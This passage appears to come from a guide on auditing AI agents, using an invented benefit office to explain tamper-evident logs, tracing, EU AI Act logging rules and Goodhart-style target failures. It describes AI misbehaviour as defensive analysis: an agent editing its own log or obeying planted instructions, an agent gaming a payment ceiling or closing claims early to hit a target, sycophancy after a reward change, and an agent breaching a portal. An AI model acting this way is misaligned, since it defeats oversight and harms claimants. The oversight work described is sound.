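| Policy version | Benefit rules, April 2026 edition; authorised limits, version 6 |
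| Requested action | Pay £420 to the verified account |
| Decision | Allow: the running total of £550 exceeds £500, but sign-off is present (step 6). Earlier hold at step 5 |
| Approver | Caseworker 118 at 15:40, after reading the calculation and the tenancy agreement |
| Answerable officer | Payments manager, staff number 042 |
| Effect | Ledger accepted £420 as entry 88310, for the 6 p.m. bank run |

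The model's release number has to come from each call, because a setting that names the model the office ordered would not change if the provider replaced that model or the software switched to a backup when the main one was busy. The policy version lets an auditor judge the payment by the rules in force on 24 September, even if the council has since changed them.

Recording the source of each input matters as much as recording the input itself. If the government later announces that its income database was wrong for a week in September, the office can use the recorded sources to find every payment that relied on the faulty data. Without them, it would have to reopen every claim from that week.

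If the household had received nothing else that week, the £420 would not have needed sign-off. The approver field should then contain "not required, total £420", because a blank field could also mean that the system had lost the approver's name.

The record has separate fields for the decision and the effect because a payment can still go through after a control issues a decision to hold it. Tallam's design uses one evidence record to link each decision to its enforcement in the network, the identity system, the device and the data. In the office, the bank's confirmation arrives later and is recorded as another event with the same claim and ledger numbers.

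Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle, since 32,000 events a week at 2 kilobytes each come to about 1.7 gigabytes in six months. Privacy is a harder problem, because a log that copied every payslip and tenancy agreement would become a second benefits database, probably with weaker protection than the first. The record above therefore points to the documents instead of copying them, so the office must keep the originals, unaltered, for as long as the log. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full records can conflict with data-protection law and suggest redaction and selective recording, but they do not establish how much an operator can remove before an audit fails.

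### Where to collect the records

An operator can collect records inside the software that runs the agent, at a gateway through which its tool calls pass, and in the systems that receive those calls, but the records from any one of these points are incomplete.

Software inside the agent can record the instructions, the model's replies, the plan and any attempts the agent abandoned before calling a tool. No other recording point has this detail. But these entries may record only what the agent reported. For example, if the agent writes "letter sent" when it hands a letter to a mail server, and the server then rejects it, the log is wrong even though nobody intended to deceive.

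A gateway records every request, including those it refuses, with its full arguments, the reply and the policy decision. The delay can be small compared with the 1 to 30 seconds that a language model typically takes to respond. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a gateway that some of them built, in which checking and recording a call took a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, and 99% took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. The tests show that a gateway is practical, but nobody outside the group has replicated them, and they did not include a complete audit of a deployed system. Aegis recorded which component made each call but only part of the chain of delegation behind it. A gateway also misses any call that the agent makes to the same system by another route.

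The receiving system, such as the payment ledger, can record what changed, whichever route the request took. It has no record of requests that the gateway stopped, and it rarely stores the reasons for the requests it receives. An operator also cannot rely on a receiving system that belongs to someone else, such as the Medicare portal, for these records.

At least one of these records must be kept where the agent cannot write to it. An agent that can edit its own log can destroy the evidence of what it did, even if it isn't trying to conceal anything. It may run a careless clean-up command or follow an instruction that someone planted in a document. A gateway that runs under the agent's own account doesn't meet this requirement, because the agent's credentials would also give it access to the gateway's files. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026), whose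 author is building a product of this kind, recommends signing each record with a key that the agent does not hold and storing the records where the agent cannot reach them.

With two collection points, the office can also check each against the other. Suppose the ledger shows 612 payments under the agent's credential one day, but the gateway recorded only 609. Either three payments bypassed the gateway or the gateway failed to record them, and the payments manager has three ledger entries to investigate. The comparison also gives the true number of payments, which is needed to calculate coverage, in this case 609 out of 612, or 99.5%.

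### Traces, spans and OpenTelemetry

To compare records from different systems, the office has to know which entries belong to the same claim. Software engineers solve this with distributed tracing. A *trace* records one whole run as a set of *spans*, each of which describes one unit of work with a start time, an end time and attributes. A span also carries the identifier of the span that started it, so the spans form a tree. For claim 20417, the top span covers the whole claim, and the spans below it cover the two database queries, the calculation, both payment requests and the letter. The agent sends the trace's identifier with each request. If the ledger stores that identifier, the office can use it to find the run behind entry 88310.

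The tree shows which step started which, but not what information each step relied on. The calculation's span doesn't show whether the income came from the database or from a payslip in the claim file, so the office still needs its field for sources.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides common formats for traces and other operating data. Its conventions for generative AI standardise the names of attributes such as the model requested, the model that replied, the agent and the tool it called, so that products from different suppliers can produce comparable records. In 2025 the conventions still had "development" status, so the names could change. Usage has also varied between suppliers. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) cites attribute names that begin with "llm", whereas OpenTelemetry's own begin with "gen_ai". An operator that adopts the conventions should record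 which version it used, because a search for one attribute name may miss records that use another.

The conventions and default settings are designed to help engineers find faults. In the 2025 versions, recording prompts and tool arguments was optional because they may contain sensitive data, so the amount and account in a payment request could go unrecorded. Tracing systems also often keep only a sample of runs to save money. A 10% sample is enough to find a slow database, but it would omit the traces of nine in ten payments. The office has to turn off sampling for payments and add its own fields for the policy version, the approver and the answerable officer.

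### Reasoning text as evidence

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and an operator may be able to log some or all of it. An auditor can decide whether a payment had the required sign-off without the reasoning, using only the fields in the table above. Naik and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that sells Traccia, therefore go too far when they argue that nobody can audit an agent's compliance after the event without the reasoning.

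Reasoning text is more useful for finding out why an agent acted. If the agent cut a payment to £370 and its reasoning contains "the payment was held, so reduce it to fit the ceiling", the office has strong evidence of why the household is £50 short. The text may omit what determined the action, and some providers release only a summary of it, so the absence of such a sentence proves much less, and a reassuring passage deserves less weight than an incriminating one.

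The value of this evidence can also change from one model to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. If an operator's checks depend on reading a model's reasoning, a model update could make those checks less effective even when the operator's own systems are working correctly.

The office can store any available reasoning text in a field labelled as the model's output, but it should never use that text to fill in the other fields. If the reasoning includes "income confirmed with the database" but the gateway has no record of a query, the office should treat the income as unconfirmed.

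### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will legally require logging for high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, including a public authority's decisions on who is eligible for essential benefits. The Act would therefore cover a benefit office in the EU, but not one in Britain that serves only local residents.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and unplanned substantial changes, and help the provider monitor the system after sale and the operator monitor it in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26(6) places the same duty on the operator. An office whose supplier holds the logs should secure access to them by contract, since the office's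 duty covers only logs it controls.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging requirement will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

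The Act prescribes specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the period of use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for a benefits system, so an office could arguably satisfy Article 12 with a log that omits the approver. It would then be unable to check whether its own sign-off rule was followed. Help Net Security suggests that any system of signed and linked records kept out of the agent's reach will satisfy the intent of Article 12. Such records could still omit the approver, because signatures can show only that nobody altered what was recorded.

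Two standards will specify some of the detail, but neither was final in mid-2026. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard that VDE summarised in an earlier draft, covers the technical side of logging. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it had just become a final draft on 5 June. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and relates it to the Act. CEN submitted that draft for comment on 28 May 2026 and lists publication for 30 May 2027, six months before the first deadline. Once the EU has cited such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. The first standard to reach that stage, EN 18286, covers quality management (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026).

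Where a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft European standard would also require logs to be kept until someone can identify and attribute the harm. The six-month minimum can be much too short for that. If the benefit office kept its logs only that long, it could delete the record of its £420 payment as early as 24 March 2027. An auditor who began work on the year's accounts in May would find the payment in the ledger but no evidence of who had approved it.

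## Protecting the record and testing whether it supports an audit

Even if the benefit office still has its record of the £420 payment when the auditor arrives in May, the auditor needs some reason to believe that nobody has changed it since September. A dishonest employee could edit the entry in seconds, and a faulty clean-up script could alter it by accident. An *audit trail* is a protected record that a third party can use to reconstruct an action, judge it and attribute it. The office therefore has to protect its record and test whether an outsider can use it for these purposes.

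### Four levels of protection

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a record on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Level | Protection | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0. None | An ordinary file or database table | Anyone with write access can change an entry and leave no sign of it |
| 1. Append-only | The storage accepts new entries but refuses to delete or reorder old ones | An administrator who controls the storage can bypass the refusal |
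| 2. Hash-chained | Each entry carries a number calculated from it and everything before it | Someone who controls the whole file can change an entry and recalculate all the later numbers |
| 3. Signed | Entries or batches carry a digital signature that outsiders can check | Whoever holds the signing key can sign a false entry, or two versions of the log |

The definitions do not require each level to include those below it, although the ranking suggests that they do. If the office signed each entry but did not chain them, an auditor could not tell that someone had removed an entire entry. The office should chain its entries and sign the latest number in the chain. It should do this from the start, because an auditor cannot use signatures added in October to rule out edits made to the log in September.

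### A hash chain by hand

A *hash function* turns an input of any length into a *digest*, a number of fixed length. In a hash chain, each digest depends on the new entry and the previous digest:

C(i) = H(C(i−1) ‖ X(i))

Here X(i) is the entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end.

A toy hash function shows how this works. It multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the payment in pounds and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts with a digest of 1.

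| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £130 | 7 × 1 + 130 = 137 | 137 |
| 2 | £420 | 7 × 137 + 420 = 1,379 | 379 |
| 3 | £310 | 7 × 379 + 310 = 2,963 | 963 |

Suppose someone changes the second payment to £320. Its digest should now be 279, but the log still has 379. If they correct that too, the third digest no longer fits, because it should be 263. Correcting the third digest makes the chain consistent again, and the only remaining evidence of the change is a copy of the original third digest, 963, if someone kept one elsewhere. Deleting the third entry is easier, since the first two still form a valid chain.

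*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) slightly overstates the protection its logging library provides. The library uses a hash chain, and the paper states that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. But the chain starts from a fixed, public value and needs no secret key, so a replay would not reveal that someone had recalculated the whole chain or removed entries from the end. The paper suggests signatures and outside timestamps for stronger protection, and an auditor would need something of that kind.

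Another weakness of the toy function is that a payment of £1,420 would also produce the digest 379. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 32-byte digests. Nobody has found two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest.

### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

An auditor checking one entry against the latest digest of a chain has to work through every entry in between. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining digests in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one digest, the root, remains.

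Take four payments of £130, £420, £310 and £275, and let the amounts stand in for their digests. To combine a pair, multiply the left number by 7, add the right one and keep the last three digits:

- 130 and 420 give 330.
- 310 and 275 give 445.
- 330 and 445 give the root, 755.

An auditor who already has the root wants proof that the £420 payment is in the log. The office sends two numbers, 130 and 445. The auditor combines 130 with 420 to get 330, then 330 with 445 to get 755, which matches the root.

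Each doubling of the log adds only one digest to the proof. A typical claim has eight steps but produces about 25 events once the office also logs the start and end of each phase, every control decision and the ledger's replies. At 4,000 claims a week, that is 5.2 million events a year. A tree with 22 levels of pairing can hold only 4.2 million events, so the log needs 23 levels, which can hold 8.4 million. A proof therefore contains 23 digests, or 736 bytes. With a hash chain, the auditor would need on average half the year's digests, about 83 megabytes.

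In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) adapted Merkle trees, which were already well known, to logs that keep growing. Their *history tree* can also prove that today's log extends yesterday's. Suppose the log contained only the first three payments yesterday, with 0 in the empty place. Then 310 and 0 gave 170, and 330 and 170 gave a root of 480. Today the office sends the auditor 330, 310 and 275. The auditor can calculate yesterday's root from 330, 310 and 0, and today's from 330, 310 and 275. If both match, the auditor knows that the first three payments are unchanged without seeing the first two.

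Proofs in practice are larger than the minimum but still small. In a log of 80 million events, the prototype that Crosby and Wallach built returned a proof of about 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. It added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, which would get through the office's whole year in 50 minutes. Certificate Transparency, a system for publicly logging websites' security certificates, uses the same kind of tree, as Nordberg (2014) noted in *Auditable logs?*

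### What cryptography cannot show

Hashes and signatures protect an entry only after it reaches the log. A payment that bypassed the gateway has no entry to protect, and if the agent logged the wrong income, the chain will preserve that error. Crosby and Wallach accept this limit and say that a malicious program could insert garbage into their log.

*Sequence numbers* help reveal lost entries. The gateway numbers each request in order before doing anything else with it. If the log contains requests 88,101 and 88,103 but not 88,102, someone has to account for the missing entry. A request that never reaches the counter leaves no gap, so numbering cannot reveal it.

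To find those requests, the office has to compare the log with the receiving system's records, as it did when the ledger had three more payments than the gateway. Comparing amounts and account numbers as well as totals also tests whether the entries are true. The bank's statement is a better check than the office's ledger because nobody in the office can edit it. Some actions leave no record in a receiving system. If the agent only reads a claimant's file, the only other evidence is the file store's access log, if it keeps one.

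*Outside anchoring* helps expose someone who rewrites the log and recalculates the whole tree. At 6 p.m. each day, the office sends the tree's root to the council's external auditor. To hide a later change to an earlier entry, someone would also have to change the auditor's copy. Entries made since the last anchor remain exposed for up to 24 hours. A dishonest office could also keep two versions of its log and send a different root to each of two auditors, so Crosby and Wallach want auditors to exchange the roots they receive, or the log's owner to publish them. Anchoring protects the log only if somebody compares the roots with it.

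Finally, different people should control the payments, the log and the signing key. One administrator with access to all three could make a payment, rewrite its record and sign the result. "Write only" storage appliances are a poor substitute for this separation because, as Crosby and Wallach pointed out, their security depends on the appliance operating correctly.

### Lifecycle trails and action certificates

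The record of the £420 payment lists model release 3.2 and instructions version 14, but not how they came to be in use. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose covers this history for a language model, from the choice of a base model through fine-tuning, evaluation and deployment to monitoring. It records technical events alongside human decisions, such as approvals and risk waivers (permission for a limited departure from a normal control). The entry for each decision includes who made it, the reasons and the versions it covers.

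In one scenario, a health system finds that patients with abnormal test results were followed up late, often after a doctor had used an AI assistant to draft the visit notes. The audit trail would show which version of the assistant and which prompt templates were in use, and who had approved the wider rollout. Reviewers would still have to read the patients' charts, because the order of events in a log does not establish that one caused another.

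*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that gives each agent action its own certificate. The system checks whether the action is admissible, opens the certificate, records what the agent assumed, waits for approval if the action needs it, and adds the outcome. Blocked actions, such as a held payment, also get certificates, so they leave evidence too.

The certificate also records whether an approval could have stopped the action. Wang distinguishes four cases:

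- the system could pause the action before it took effect;
- the evidence arrived only afterwards;
- another control system enforced the decision;
- the action ran under the agent platform's own control, with no firm gate.

Two logs might both contain "approved by caseworker 118", although only one of the caseworkers had the power to stop the money.

The benefit office needs both kinds of record. The trail shows who put version 14 into service, the certificate shows whether the sign-off on the £420 was a real barrier, and the version number links them. If the office can build only one at first, it should choose the certificates. Approvals of a new version often survive in emails and tickets, but nobody can reconstruct the state of a payment control months later.

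The evidence for both designs is thin. Ojewale and colleagues offer a working library but no measurements of its use in an organisation. Wang, of the company Ond Holdings, replayed 24 scenarios on four kinds of agent platform and reports that the system chose the expected response in all 96 runs. This is weak evidence, because the scenarios are not public and come from the same project as the system. It is more informative that the certificates contained only about 52% of the receipts expected from the platforms, because some platforms report an action only after it has happened. In another test, Wang removed the component that protects integrity. The decisions were still all correct, but the share of actions with complete proof fell from 100% to 71%, which shows that a system can make the right decision and be unable to prove it later.

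A provider may refuse to share its own logs with the office. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the provider instead publish a signed pointer to a log entry, containing the entry's identifier, a digest and a few harmless fields. If a dispute later forces the provider to produce the entry, the office can check whether it is the original.

### When the log is missing

Text often leaves the system that produced it. For example, a caseworker may copy a paragraph from an agent's report into an email, which will contain no trace identifier. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao et al., 2026) tests whether an auditor can still work out which agent wrote which part. In the paper's method, each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor with the keys scans the text in overlapping windows, finds the key that best fits each window, and looks for the points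 where the best-fitting key changes.

When four to six agents worked together, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. Two commercial language models given the text without the keys attributed less than a third correctly.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed all the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks and tried to identify the agent responsible for each failure. Accuracy was 21.5% to 24.5% with the recovery method, depending on the search procedure, and at most about 4% without it.

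The accuracy figures of about 85% and about 23% in *Auditable Agents* measure different tasks, and the auditor had no names in the first experiment either. The gap between them therefore does not show the effect of removing names. The fair comparison for the 23% is with results on transcripts that kept their names, which *Auditable Agents* leaves out. On those transcripts, the search procedures found the responsible agent in only 33% to 54% of cases. Finding the cause of a failure is hard even with the names, and removing them roughly halves the success rate.

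Answers that are wrong at least three times in four may give an investigator a starting point, but they do not justify disciplining an employee or billing a supplier. The method also requires every agent to use its key from the beginning. An office that rents its model would normally need the provider to build this in. Heavy rewriting of the text weakens the signal, and the researchers did not test deliberate removal or forgery.

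For the benefit office, the most serious limit is that a bank transfer contains no generated text, so analysing word choice can't show whether a caseworker approved the £420. The office should treat missing payment records as a failed control, even if some of the agent's text survives.

### Claimants' privacy and staff surveillance

A log good enough for an audit also contains a great deal of information about claimants and caseworkers. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording facts about an event rather than its full text, and keeping fuller records separately under stricter access controls. The benefit office already keeps payslips out of its main log.

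Redacting a field changes the entry, so its digest no longer matches. The office can avoid this by joining each sensitive value to a long random number, logging only the digest of the two together, and keeping the value and the number in a separate store. To redact the value, it deletes both from that store. The digest stays in the log, so every proof still works. Without the random number, a computer could quickly hash all 100 million possible eight-digit British bank account numbers and find the one that matches.

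Whole entries also need deletion dates. Crosby and Wallach's history tree can carry labels that pass up from the entries to the root. They use these labels for "safe deletion", in which the log's owner deletes old events and proves that it removed no others. The office could label each entry with the date from which it may be deleted, and each branch with the latest date below it. When that date passes, the office can delete the whole branch and keep only its digest and label. An auditor can then confirm that every missing entry had passed its deletion date. The label allows deletion but does not require it, so the office can keep the records of a disputed claim for longer. It should base the dates on how long people can appeal or auditors can ask questions.

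Records about staff are harder to handle. If a payment turns out to be wrong, it matters that caseworker 118 approved it four seconds after opening the file. But a manager could use the same data to rank caseworkers by speed, which would encourage them to approve payments without reading the files. Ojewale and colleagues warn that keeping logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers, and they want access to the logs to be auditable too.

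The office therefore divides access into three tiers:

- The people who monitor the agent every day see figures for the whole team.
- A reviewer sees names and documents, but only for the claims in the sample.
- An investigator can see one caseworker's history if there is a specific case and someone outside her line of management agrees.

Each time someone opens a record in the second or third tier, the system adds an entry to the log.

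### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues propose a short disclosure called the Auditability Card, modelled on the "model cards" that developers publish with machine-learning models. It contains six questions. The answers below are for the invented office.

| Question | What to disclose | The benefit office's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Which relevant actions the system records | Queries, payments, letters and claim closures, including failed attempts |
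| Phases | Which phases of a run the record covers | All phases of a claim, with holds and retries separate |
| Policies | Which rules someone can check mechanically | The £500 ceiling, verified accounts and sign-offs; fairness needs human review |
| Attribution | How far back the chain of responsibility goes | To the caseworker and the payments manager; nobody at the model's provider |
| Integrity | What protects the record from changes | A Merkle tree with a signed root, sent to the external auditor daily |
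| Missing logs | What happens if logs are lost or detached | The ledger and bank still show amounts and recipients, but approvals are lost |

The first five questions correspond to the paper's five conditions for a defensible audit. The sixth is a stress test, and its answers may be the most revealing. Nian and colleagues concede in their own example, a partial card for the Aegis gateway, that the gateway has no built-in way to recover missing logs.

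The card has no pass mark, and organisations use it to describe their own systems. It is still useful because a buyer can see a gap before signing a contract, and because each answer is a claim that somebody can test.

### Reconstructing ten actions

To test the claims, the office asks a reviewer from outside the agent's team to draw ten recent actions at random and reconstruct each from the record alone. The audit log may have gaps, so she draws the ten from a combined list of payments in the ledger, letters on the mail server and requests the gateway refused.

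For each action she may use the audit trail and the documents it points to, but she may not ask the staff. She writes down:

1. what the agent did, when, and on what information;
2. what led up to it, including any holds, retries and approvals;
3. whether the action complied with each rule that applied, using the versions in force at the time;
4. who had to answer for it;
5. whether the entry's proof matches a root that the external auditor holds.

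She waits until her account is complete before comparing it with the ledger, the bank statement and the memories of the people involved. An action passes if she could answer all five points and nothing contradicts her answers. An answer such as "Probably the duty caseworker" counts as a failure, even if the guess is right.

Suppose seven of the ten pass. Two payments have no approver's name because the sign-off screen stopped sending it after an update three weeks earlier. The third failure is a letter whose template someone has since overwritten, so the reviewer cannot tell what the household received.

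Checking ten actions is enough to find faults like the missing name, which affects every signed-off payment since the update, but would probably miss rarer ones. If one action in 50 could not be reconstructed, all ten randomly chosen actions would still pass about 82% of the time. A perfect result therefore shows only that the record probably has no common gap.

The office repairs the sign-off screen, keeps every version of its templates from then on, and samples ten new actions. The repair does not restore the approval records for payments made during those three weeks. Unless the sign-off system kept its own log, the office has to ask its caseworkers which of those payments they remember approving, and record their answers as recollections.

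## Checking that the optimisation target still serves the mandate

An outside reviewer could reconstruct ten payments perfectly from the benefit office's records and still not know whether the agent was serving the scheme. Every payment might be within the ceiling, signed off and sent to the right account while eligible households had valid claims rejected. To detect this, the office has to track both the target it tunes the agent to improve and a separate measure of how well the agent serves the mandate.

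In the invented office, the target measure is the share of claims closed within five working days, which rises from 78% to 91% over six months. Over the same period, the share of correct decisions in a weekly audit falls from 94% to 88%.

### How a target improves while the mandate suffers

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four ways this can happen.

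*Regressional* failure occurs because picking the highest score also picks good luck. Suppose each version of the agent's instructions has a true quality G, and its score is M = G + noise, where the noise might be an easy week of claims. If both are normally distributed and the noise averages zero, the expected true advantage of a version is

σ²(G) ÷ (σ²(G) + σ²(noise)) × (its score − the average score)

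If quality and noise vary equally, a version that scores 6 points above average is only about 3 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant say no choice of measure avoids this. It does little harm, though, because the top-scoring version is still better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because people can calculate how much to discount the score.

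*Extremal* failure occurs when optimisation pushes the score into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Suppose 15% of claims depend on a document that takes a household more than five working days to obtain. Up to 85%, the agent can raise its score by opening files sooner, which also helps households. At 91%, the agent must be closing at least six claims in every hundred, or 240 a week, without the document they depend on. The office could have calculated the 85% limit before setting any target, and treated a higher score as a warning.

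The Medicare portal breach may be an example of this involving an agent. If OpenAI's training rewarded the agent for getting the spending figure, regardless of how it did so, a higher score stopped serving the purpose once the open route to the figure failed.

*Causal* failure comes from acting on a correlation without knowing what produces it. The office notices that claims with few document requests close quickly and correctly, so it instructs the agent to request fewer documents. Those claims needed few documents because they were simple, and requesting fewer documents does not simplify the others. The most direct version changes only the measure, for example by closing a claim on day five and reopening it under a new number on day six.

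*Adversarial* failure involves someone else with different goals. If the office pays its supplier per closed claim, the supplier has a reason to tune the system to close claims, whatever happens to the households. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the possibly untrue story of a bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category and that Goodhart's original law was not about regressional effects. Both objections seem fair, but an operator can still use the taxonomy's four labels because they call for different repairs. The operator should discount a lucky score (regressional), stop pushing a target past its natural ceiling (extremal), withdraw an instruction that rests on a false cause (causal), and change a contract that pays for the wrong thing (adversarial).

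El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Long tails, where very large gaps are rare but not negligible, favour the harmful result.

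The more versions of the instructions an office tries, the more likely it is to select one with a harmful loophole. Suppose five in every 1,000 possible versions contain a loophole that raises closures enormously and harms households. If the office tries ten versions and keeps the best, the chance that a loophole is among them is about 5%. If an automated tool tries 1,000, the chance is over 99%, and the tool will select a version with the loophole because it scores highest. The office should therefore record how many versions it tried as well as which one it chose.

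### When the mandate changes

The target can also stop serving the mandate because the mandate has changed. *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (Basir, 2026) distinguishes between drift relative to a fixed norm and a change in the norm itself. Either could cause a falling audit score. If the agent has drifted, the office corrects it, but if the norm has changed, the office has to rewrite the instructions and perhaps the target.

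The nightly comparison with the council's register detects a new edition of the benefit rules, but not a court ruling that changes how officials must read an old rule, or a council decision that families in temporary accommodation should be paid within two days. After that decision, a five-day target is too long for those families, even if the agent meets it every time.

When the mandate changes, the office can score the same old sample under both the old and new readings of the rules. Suppose caseworkers find 282 of 300 decisions correct under the April reading and 270 under the October reading. The decisions are the same, so the 12 extra errors come entirely from the change in the rules. From October, the office starts a new line on its chart at 90%. Without scoring the sample twice, it might spend weeks looking for a fault in the agent. Worse, its reviewers might keep applying the April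 reading and miss the extra errors.

### Finding the target actually in force

The target in the baseline may not be the only one. An operator should look for it in four places:

- the *reward*, meaning whatever the provider's training scored highly;
- the *instructions*, including every monthly edit;
- the supplier's later tuning, which may use customers' ratings or completion rates;
- the incentives of the staff who supervise the system.

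The office controls the instructions and the incentives. If caseworkers' appraisals count files cleared per day, questioning the agent's work will hurt a caseworker's appraisal, and editing the instructions will not change that. The office depends on its supplier for the reward and the tuning, so it should ask in writing which signals the supplier uses and require notice when they change.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how much can change on the supplier's side. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes combined to weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in check. The new version did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in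 live comparisons seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April, after the model had flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger.

OpenAI made this diagnosis itself and did not report how much each change contributed. Still, it is clear enough that the measures of approval were favourable, that the people who judged the behaviour directly were uneasy, and that the company gave more weight to the measures. An organisation whose staff used ChatGPT that weekend had a system with a different target, even though the organisation had not changed its own instructions.

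Documents can be incomplete, so the office should also test what the agent is optimising for. It writes claims in which speed and correctness conflict, such as one where the household explains that its landlord's letter will arrive on day six, and an agent that serves the mandate would wait for the letter. After every change of model or instructions, the office runs twenty such claims in a test copy and counts how many the agent closes early. If the count goes from one to nine after an update, the effective target has probably changed, even if the supplier's release notes don't mention it.

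### A measure the agent cannot influence

The mandate measure has to be one the agent can't influence, and several obvious candidates fail this requirement. The agent writes the letters that tell households how to appeal, so a less helpful letter would lower the number of successful appeals. Satisfaction surveys mostly reach households that got a decision they understood. Rent arrears and evictions matter most to the scheme and are harder for the agent to affect through paperwork, but they appear late and have many other causes.

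The office therefore checks the agent's decisions mainly by having caseworkers decide a sample of claims again. Each week someone outside the agent's team picks the claims at random after they have closed, so nobody can give them special treatment. A caseworker decides each one from the original documents under the current rules, without seeing the agent's answer, because someone who sees it first might simply agree with it.

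The agent can still influence the result in one way, by choosing which documents to request, because the claim file contains only the evidence it gathered. A reviewer who read only the file could find a closure reasonable even though one more question would have established that the household was eligible. The reviewer therefore contacts the household in every sampled claim that ended without payment.

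Reviewers also make mistakes, so two caseworkers separately decide 30 of the sampled claims. If they disagree on three, small changes in the office's accuracy figure may come from the reviewers. Reviewing 300 claims a week at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours, nearly three full-time jobs. An office that cannot spare that time every week should audit fewer claims and accept a less precise answer before it switches to a quicker measure that the agent can influence.

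The best-known example of a mistaken measure involved no gaming. US hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give extra help to people with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with the actual health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

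The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. But at the 97th percentile, the score at which patients were automatically put forward for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients (4.8 against 3.8). Closing this gap would have raised the Black share of patients put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* that unequal access to care lowers spending on minority patients, so cost is a biased proxy for illness.

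In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the hospital had ignored an additional cause, because spending depends on access as well as illness. Better prediction of cost would not have helped, and a monitor that tracked only prediction error would have shown no problem for years. The researchers instead needed diagnoses and test results, split by group. Their count of chronic illnesses missed any that doctors had not diagnosed, but results for blood pressure and diabetes supported the same conclusion. With the manufacturer, they then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the disparity by 84%. The study predates language-model agents, but any office that picks a target because the data are easy to get can repeat the mistake.

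### Reading the benefit office's figures

The baseline required 200 claims to be re-decided each week and allowed up to eight wrong decisions. At launch, caseworkers found that 6% of decisions were wrong, no worse than before the agent was introduced. At that rate, a sample of 200 would contain 12 errors on average, and the agent would lose its power to pay in about 85% of weeks. The office had set the threshold without first measuring the normal error rate. It increased the sample to 300 and used the launch result as its reference.

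In the launch audit 282 of 300 decisions were correct (94%). Six months later the figure is 264 (88%). The standard error of the difference between two such shares is

√(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 300 + 0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 300) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

The fall of 6 points is about 2.6 times that. If nothing had changed, a gap this large in either direction would occur in about 1% of such comparisons. An office that makes a new comparison every week has a higher chance of seeing at least one false alarm, but this result deserves an investigation.

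Someone could defend the agent by pointing out that the mandate is to pay on time as well as correctly. Of 4,000 claims a week, the number decided correctly has dropped from 3,760 to 3,520. But if quick and slow claims are decided equally accurately, the number decided correctly *within five days* has risen from 2,933 to 3,203. On these figures, 270 households gain from the change and 240 lose, and we can't use statistics to decide whether that is a good exchange.

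The exchange looks much worse when the errors are separated by kind. At launch, the 18 wrong decisions comprised 15 wrong amounts and three eligible households left with nothing. Six months later, the 36 wrong decisions comprise 16 wrong amounts and 20 eligible households left with nothing. Households left with nothing account for 17 of the 18 additional errors, which scales up to roughly 230 more eligible households a week. The head of benefits can still defend the exchange, but she now has to justify a typical loss of the whole payment against a typical gain of receiving it a few days sooner.

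### Harder claims or a gamed target

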